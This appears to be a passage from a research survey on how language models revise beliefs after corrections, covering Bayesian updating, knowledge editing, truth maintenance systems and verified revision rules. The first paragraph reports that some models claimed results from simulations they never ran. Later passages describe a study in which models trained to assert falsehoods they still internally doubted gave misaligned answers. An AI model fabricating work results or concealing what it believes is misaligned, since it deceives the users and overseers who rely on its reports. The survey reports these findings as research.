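With reasoning, the three models that supported it came very close to the right probabilities, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips. In a harder version, no simple formula gives the chance of each result, so the model has to estimate it by simulation. Reasoning alone wasn't enough. Models identified the need for a simulation, but some reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

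This shows that models can apply Bayes' rule when the prompt gives them what they need for the calculation. A news report about a footballer doesn't include the probability that a player lives near his club, so the model has to estimate it. The paper's second task, a game of 20 questions about animals, is closer to this because the model supplies its own estimates and the researchers check whether its updates agree with them. Reasoning improved agreement for all three models, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

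Tools can also make beliefs worse. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) found on four reasoning benchmarks that evidence from tools helped when the model's initial belief was weak but did harm when that belief was strong. The paper recommends that a model give up a strong belief only if the outside evidence is expected to be stronger. With an outdated fact, however, the model may be very confident and wrong.

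### Many updates in a row

Small errors in updating can add up over a conversation. Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, asked models for probabilities before and after seeing evidence on 4,975 problems. They fitted a simple equation to the results:

log q̃(i) = α × (log q(i) + log b(i)) + c

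Here q(i) is the model's probability for answer i before the evidence, b(i) is the strength of the evidence for that answer, and q̃(i) is the probability afterwards. The constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. A Bayesian agent has α = 1. Across all models and problems, Farmer and colleagues estimated α at 1.163, so the models tended to exaggerate.

Suppose a model thinks two answers are equally likely and then sees evidence that favors the first by four to one. A Bayesian agent would give the first answer a probability of 80%, and this model would give it about 83%. The error is small, but α multiplies the old belief as well as the evidence. If the model started at 80% and then read five irrelevant messages, its probability would rise to 95% under the equation.

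The order of the evidence would matter too. After two pieces of evidence, the model would have multiplied the first by α twice and the second only once, giving them weights of about 1.35 and 1.16. A Bayesian agent gives both a weight of 1, so it reaches the same conclusion in either order.

These calculations assume that α stays constant, but it probably doesn't. When Farmer and colleagues repeated the procedure with GPT-5.2, they often got lower values in later rounds. A falling α could slow the growth in confidence, but if it fell below 1, the model would start to forget what it had learned. They treat α as a description of each set-up rather than a fixed property of a model, so their estimates don't establish whether repeated updates stabilize.

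The estimate also depends on how the researchers converted signals such as a verifier's score into evidence strengths. If they underestimated those strengths, a rational model would appear to exaggerate the evidence. Still, prompts with a higher α also gave less reliable probabilities. The average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the answers were right was 0.11 for prompts with an α of 1.03 and 0.21 for those with an α of 1.26.

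Dies and colleagues repeatedly challenged models on beliefs that started with the same probability. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs moved more. A belief counted as less stable if it fell below the threshold more often when the researchers paired it with other statements. Checking a belief's probability once, after a correction, therefore doesn't show whether the belief will survive the rest of the conversation.

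### Which conditions reasoning improves

Reasoning helps most when a model can find the right answer by working through text already in its context. It therefore helps with closure and Bayes' rule, where each written step can supply something the next one needs. It helps less with the success and consistency postulates, which the models tested in AGM-Bench already satisfied at high rates.

There is less evidence about whether models make minimal changes and leave unrelated beliefs alone. AGM-Bench reports that reasoning models do better on single revisions, but that result isn't specific to these two conditions. Park and colleagues found that reasoning kept models from abandoning many conclusions, but models still got a quarter of the answers wrong on the simplest task. The only direct comparison on the Darwiche–Pearl postulates favors ordinary chat models, at least in that their performance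 declines more slowly.

Reasoning also doesn't make a model consistent from one conversation to the next. Filbry and colleagues tested this with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a film will score at least 95% with critics and a 50% chance that it won't. Someone could sell it bets on both outcomes for a total of $1.10, and exactly one of them would pay out $1.

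The researchers asked three models for probabilities of related events, such as the same event in different words, or one event that includes another. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half the cases allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions together, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

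The models can apparently follow the rules of probability when they can see their earlier answers. Filbry and colleagues therefore recommend that a model carry an explicit record of its beliefs from one conversation to the next. People could also inspect this record.

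## Which failures matter when correcting a belief, and what combined methods offer

If a model still names Paris Saint-Germain as Messi's club after an operator has corrected it, the operator can find the error by asking one question. That question will not catch the error if the model answers Inter Miami but still suggests a hotel in Paris to a fan who wants to see Messi's next home match.

### What each failure costs

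The harm from a failed correction depends on how many wrong answers it causes each day and how long it takes someone to notice. If the old club appears in 100 answers a day and a user complains after two days, people have received 200 wrong answers. If an outdated league appears in ten answers a day but goes unnoticed for 300 days, they have received 3,000. Hidden failures also take longer to repair, because the operator first has to find out which answers are wrong.

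This is a rough ranking on that basis, with the costliest failure at the top:

| Failure | Example | What reveals it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated facts change | The model gets Messi's mother wrong | Someone happens to ask and knows the answer | Undo the change, or correct each damaged fact |
| Implied facts stay old | It names Inter Miami but puts Messi in Ligue 1 | Questions about consequences | Correct each consequence, or get the model to derive it |
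| The correction can't be withdrawn cleanly | The report was false, and the model still places Messi in the United States | Questions about consequences after the withdrawal | Restore the earlier weights, if the operator kept them |
| The correction gives way under pressure | The model returns to Paris Saint-Germain when a user insists | Long or argumentative conversations | Supply a source with the correction |
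| The old belief survives in direct answers | The model still names Paris Saint-Germain | One question | Repeat or strengthen the correction |
| The correction ends with the conversation | The next user hears the old club | The first question in a new conversation | Add the correction to every conversation |

How to rank these failures is a judgment that depends on how the model is used. Giving way under pressure might come first for a medical chatbot whose patients argue with it. The last failure does little harm because it is predictable. Language models keep no state between conversations, as Perrier and Bennett explain in *Position*, so an operator knows in advance that someone has to supply the fact again.

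Damage to unrelated facts is hard to find because it isn't obvious which questions to ask. If an edit spoiled 1% of a model's other answers, 100 randomly chosen questions would miss the damage entirely 37% of the time. About 300 questions would give a 95% chance of finding at least one spoiled answer.

Changing one belief can also damage many others. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) reversed a small model's verdict on each of 10,444 claims, one at a time, and recorded which other verdicts changed. The most disruptive 5% of these edits each turned at least 211 correct verdicts into wrong ones. The researchers inspected parts of the resulting network of linked beliefs and saw no reason why one belief affected another. Their models had only about 100 million parameters, so the figures may not apply to current models.

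### Right answers that hide a failure

A model can also fail to use a fact it has learned. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tested eight models on 300 false premises, presented alone and inside routine tasks. Models that reliably corrected a premise presented alone often failed to correct it in a task. An operator who asked only "Where does Messi play?" therefore wouldn't discover that the model still helps people plan trips to see him play in Paris.

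Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, used a game about capital cities to test how the facts a model has learned affect its decisions. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital is in a given group of four cities. A fixed rule then uses the answers to pick one of eight cards, and still picks the right card if one answer is wrong. They first trained the model on false capitals, then on the true ones.

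In direct comparisons, the corrected model preferred the true capital at least 96.4% of the time. In the game, it led to the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A model with the same correction training but no earlier false training scored 88.4%.

After correction, the model's yes-or-no answers had become almost random. It answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was right and 49.0% of those where it was wrong. The old falsehoods did not mislead it, since the rule picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. The result comes from one model and three runs. When the false statements had been added alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy after correction was 82.7%, so the damage depends on how the error was introduced.

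Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Of the trained models' 36 answers, 15 included the claim that there had been arson arrests, but only seven of those gave the figure 183, so a search for that number would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

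If a model learns a new answer but keeps its old belief, that belief may still affect its behavior elsewhere. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on false versions of 12 facts it knew. They prepared two sets of training answers for each fact. For one set, they told the model writing the answers to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described to it a world in which the falsehood was true. They removed these instructions before training.

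Every trained model stated the falsehood. But among the models trained on the instructed answers, those whose internal states still favored the true fact more strongly, as measured by a probe, gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions more often. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. Describing a world caused less misalignment than training on the instructed answers for 11 of the 12 facts.

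Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that true corrections carry the same risk, because a model can't distinguish a true update that contradicts what it has learned from a falsehood. They didn't test true corrections, events after the model's cut-off or synthetic documents. The two sets of answers may also differ in more than believability, since text by a writer told to hide something could itself teach concealment. Still, the result is a reason to check whether the old belief has gone, as well as whether the new answer has appeared.

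### Three corrections compared

For an outdated fact such as Messi's club, a weight edit based on one sentence fails worst. It usually passes the direct test, but it often leaves the model's answer about his league unchanged. It also carries no date, so nothing in it preserves the fact that Messi played in Paris in May 2023. A dated statement in the context avoids both problems more often. A model that only rereads its own reasoning can't learn about the transfer, but that failure is easy to see because the model keeps naming the old club.

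Suppose the model learned by mistake that Inter Miami plays in the Mexican league. This could affect its answers about the club's opponents, its away matches and the league each of its players competes in. If the model works these answers out from the club's league when someone asks, correcting that one fact fixes them all, but if it learned them separately, each needs its own correction.

Trace revision fails worst here because it repairs one answer at a time, and an editor can change only the steps the model writes down. Training on documents suits this case better because the documents can cover many consequences, if someone can list them. Hase and colleagues note that listing them gets harder as a belief becomes more central. They cite W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian's "web of beliefs", in which any belief can be overturned but core beliefs are harder to overturn than peripheral ones. Edits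 to core beliefs would therefore test a method most severely, but nobody has a list of correct answers to check the results against.

In the third case, the operator has acted on a false report and Messi never left Paris. Document training now fails worst because of the same effects that made it attractive. It has spread the error to many related answers and made the model more likely to defend it. If the operator can't cleanly remove the added weights, training the model on the truth again may not be enough, since Tian and Rizoiu's corrected model shows that this can restore the answer without restoring decisions that depend on it. With an edit store, the operator can delete the entry, but conclusions the system drew from it and saved may remain.

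An operator who is unsure of a correction should therefore put it in the store first and change the weights only after it has held up for a while.

### Whether real errors are harder to fix

Most editing tests replace a true answer with a false one, but operators usually want to do the reverse. The evidence that implanting falsehoods is easier comes from the 2021 study by Hase and colleagues, who edited a small question-answering model. Edits that changed the model's answer to an alternative from its own list of likely answers succeeded 97.4% of the time. Edits that changed it to the correct answer succeeded 94.5% of the time, so the failure rate roughly doubled, from 2.6% to 5.5%.

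The alternatives may have been easier to implant only because the model already considered them likely. An absurd falsehood could well be harder to implant than the truth, which would fit the later finding that a statement's probability before document training largely predicts how well the model comes to believe it.

The model's real errors were also less consistent than its correct answers. When its answer was right, it gave the same answer to a rewording of the question 91.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% when its answer was wrong. Correcting an error may therefore require replacing several wrong answers to the same question. The edits raised agreement on the wrongly answered questions to 94.5%.

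Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* that the usual test sets also fail to check that the model was wrong before the edit. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a method corrects errors. Their test, HalluEditBench, uses errors that models actually make.

In a more recent study, Tian and Rizoiu corrected errors that they had implanted themselves. Hase and colleagues warned in 2024 that results may depend on how researchers induce such errors. They suggested using facts that changed after a model's training cut-off, though these may not represent older misunderstandings. A fairer comparison would match each correct answer with a false one to which the model assigns the same probability. If both were equally easy to implant, plausibility would explain the gap.

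### What coherence costs in computation

Hase and colleagues question how much computation a model should spend on staying consistent, and they knew of no editing study that gave the competing methods equal computation. Most methods at the time needed no more than 20 to 40 steps of gradient descent, but a future method might search a model's beliefs for contradictions and score better simply because it used more computation.

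Checking corrections thoroughly for contradictions soon takes a lot of computation. A store of 2,000 corrections contains 1,999,000 pairs that might conflict, and checking only pairs would miss some contradictions. For example, "Messi plays for Inter Miami", "Inter Miami plays in Major League Soccer" and "Messi does not play in Major League Soccer" can't all be true, though any two of them can.

An operator can pay for coherence once, in training, or a little with every question. Let K be the number of corrected facts, T the cost of training in one fact, Q the number of questions users will ask, and q the extra cost of retrieval and reasoning per question. Training is cheaper when:

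K × T < Q × q

The lower price that Slocum and colleagues paid to generate documents was $16 a fact. If retrieval and reasoning add half a cent to each question, training in one fact at that price pays off after 3,200 questions, and training in 2,000 facts after 6.4 million. Both figures would be higher if they included the cost of the training run itself. For facts that change every month, these costs would recur every month.

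Training also uses compute on consequences that nobody asks about, while a model that reasons at inference time derives only the ones a question requires. But the model has to derive the same consequence again each time, and may not get the same result. Saving each conclusion would avoid the repetition, but the system must be able to identify which conclusions to discard when a correction changes.

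### A record that keeps its reasons

Doyle's truth maintenance system can tell which conclusions to discard because it keeps the reasons for them. It marks a statement IN if the system currently accepts it and OUT if not. Suppose that a newspaper and the club have both reported Messi's transfer, and that both later retract:

| Statement | Recorded reasons | Both reports stand | Newspaper retracts | Club retracts too |
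|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's report stands | Entered directly | IN | OUT | OUT |
| The club's announcement stands | Entered directly | IN | IN | OUT |
| Inter Miami plays in Major League Soccer | Entered directly | IN | IN | IN |
| Messi plays for Inter Miami | The newspaper's report, or the club's announcement | IN | IN | OUT |
| Messi plays in Major League Soccer | He plays for Inter Miami, and Inter Miami plays in that league | IN | IN | OUT |
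| Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain | Older records say so, and "Messi plays for Inter Miami" is OUT | OUT | OUT | IN |

When the newspaper retracts its report, the system takes these steps:

1. It marks the newspaper's report OUT.
2. It follows the stored links to the statements that rely on the report. Here the only one is "Messi plays for Inter Miami".
3. It looks for another reason for that statement whose parts are all IN, and finds the club's announcement.
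4. It leaves the statement IN. Nothing that depends on the statement has to change, so Messi stays in Major League Soccer.

When the club retracts too, no reason is left to believe the new club or league, so both go OUT. Paris Saint-Germain comes back IN because the condition for believing it holds again. Language models often mishandle retractions like the newspaper's.

The system also has to reject circular reasons. If the record listed "Messi plays in Major League Soccer" as a reason for believing that he plays for Inter Miami, the two statements could support each other even after both reports were removed. A reason therefore counts only if it traces back to statements that don't depend on the conclusion.

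In August 2026, Almeida and Casals published a roadmap for using such systems to carry out AGM's operations. It relies on kernels, which are the smallest sets of recorded statements that imply a given conclusion. Write n for the newspaper's report, c for the club's announcement and m for "Messi plays for Inter Miami". If the record contains n, c, n → m and c → m, then m has two kernels:

{n, n → m} and {c, c → m}

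To give up m, the system has to remove at least one statement from every kernel. Removing only n leaves the kernel that contains c intact, so m still follows.

A truth maintenance system's stored links help find the kernels, though a program still has to filter out sets that aren't minimal. The links don't determine which statement in a kernel to give up. The system could reject the newspaper's report or the rule that such reports are reliable, and to choose between them it needs a ranking from a person, data or rules of thumb.

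Almeida and Casals show that if the system then revises by the Levi identity, the revision satisfies success as long as the new statement is consistent and the system removes something from each kernel. This guarantee covers only the record. They call the combination of AGM's standards and older algorithms a design hypothesis, and they haven't compared its speed with that of modern logic solvers.

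Johan de Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system, from 1986, labels each statement with every set of assumptions that would support it. An operator could use these labels to see what would change if the club's announcement proved false, before withdrawing anything. The drawback is the number of possible sets, which exceeds a million with only 20 assumptions.

Withdrawing a revision cleanly also requires memory. According to Almeida and Casals, most methods for repeated revision store some information about how the agent reached its beliefs, but not enough to undo a change. One approach, radical revision, excludes every possible world in which the new statement is false, so no later report can reverse the revision. A record meant for corrections should therefore keep its full history.

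### BeliefBank and REFLEX

Researchers have already paired language models with such records. BeliefBank, which Nora Kassner and colleagues introduced in 2021, stores a model's yes-or-no answers together with rules that connect them, such as "if something is a bird, it has wings". A constraint solver searches for the set of answers to reverse, at the lowest total penalty, so that the rest fit the rules. The system also includes relevant stored beliefs when it asks the model later questions. Hase and colleagues noted at the time that such a correction doesn't carry over to other questions it might be relevant to.

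REFLEX (2023) also gets the rules from the model. The model generates reasons for and against each possible answer, then reasons for those reasons, and a solver picks the combination of beliefs with the least conflict.

Both systems penalize breaking a rule instead of forbidding it, so they reduce contradictions without guaranteeing consistency. They also don't guarantee that the correction is kept. Suppose the penalty for reversing a belief equals the model's confidence in it, and the model is 90% confident in the old belief, Paris Saint-Germain, and 60% confident in the correction, Inter Miami. Rejecting the correction then carries the smaller penalty, so the solver rejects it. To ensure the correction is kept, an operator has to hold it fixed and let the solver change only the other beliefs.

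### Revision rules with machine-checked proofs

A system can also require proof that its revision rule meets the postulates. Reservoir's *reviser* is a software package for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Its record is a finite list of simple statements and negations. To revise the record B by a statement b, the rule deletes the negation of b and adds b:

B ∗ b = (B without ¬b) + b

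Lean has checked proofs that this rule satisfies success, inclusion, vacuity and consistency in the forms that apply to such lists. The package also includes a proof that the record stays consistent through any sequence of these steps.

The package also includes the drastic rule, which discards the whole record whenever a new statement conflicts with it, and a proof that this rule violates DP2. For example, if the record contains two unrelated statements, a and b, a false report of ¬a leaves only ¬a. A later denial of that report leaves only a, so b is lost. The ordinary rule ends with both a and b, as it should.

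Even under the ordinary rule, deleting a correction doesn't by itself restore the belief it replaced. If the system revises {a, b} by ¬a and then deletes ¬a, only b remains. To restore a, the system has to consult its history, which the package keeps as a list of steps.

These proofs are possible because the record is simple, but that simplicity also limits them. "Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain" and "Messi plays for Inter Miami" are separate statements in the record, and neither negates the other, so the record can contain both and still count as consistent. The operator also has to add "Messi does not play for Paris Saint-Germain", and his new league can't be derived from the record.

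In Reservoir's full design, a language model proposes revision rules together with proofs, and Lean accepts only the rules whose proofs hold. The paper lists this part as future work. Even when it is built, the proofs will cover what happens to the record but not what the model tells a user.

### Training revised reasoning into the weights

To make a correction last when nobody supplies the record, a developer can train the model to answer without the correction as it answers with it. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Editing*, do this by adding a second term to ordinary fine-tuning. Write q for the question, x for the response and c for text stating the new fact:

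L = L_FT + λ × KL( P(x | c, q, θ) ‖ P(x | q, θ) )

L_FT trains the model to give the new answer. The KL term measures how differently the model responds with and without the correction, and λ sets its weight. At each step, the method holds the response with the correction fixed and moves the response without it toward that target. The target improves as the model learns, whereas the story-based training described earlier uses a fixed copy of the original model as its teacher.

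Qi and colleagues also show why the extra text matters. Suppose the model writes a continuation after the new answer x\*, with no correction in its context, and then trains on its own text. The loss splits into two parts:

−log P(x\* | q, θ) + KL( P(rest | q, x\*, θ) ‖ P(rest | q, x\*, θ) )

The second part compares a distribution with itself, so it is zero, and the model learns nothing beyond the answer. A model can learn from its own text only with outside information, such as a correction or a check on its steps.

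The same idea extends to reasoning. The developer puts the correction in the context, has the model write reasoning traces, discards those with wrong steps, and trains the model on the rest with the correction removed from the context. Training on a teacher's traces in this way has made models less likely to reject a new fact when they reason.

None of this guarantees that the model will satisfy any postulate. Even if the KL term were zero for every question, the model would only answer as it does with the correction in its context, including any contradictions among those answers. Training covers only a sample of questions, so answers to other questions may differ. Training also protects unrelated beliefs only if putting the correction in the context doesn't affect them, and irrelevant text sometimes changes a model's conclusions.

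A record with reasons can at least guide the training and the tests. When Messi's club changes, the system can list every statement that has gone IN or OUT. The developer can then generate reasoning examples for those statements and later ask the model about each one. If the developer stores the resulting weight change separately, they can withdraw the correction by removing that change, then ask the same questions again. This routine check would reveal an outdated league, but it could still miss a consequence that nobody entered in the record, such as which city's hotels to recommend.
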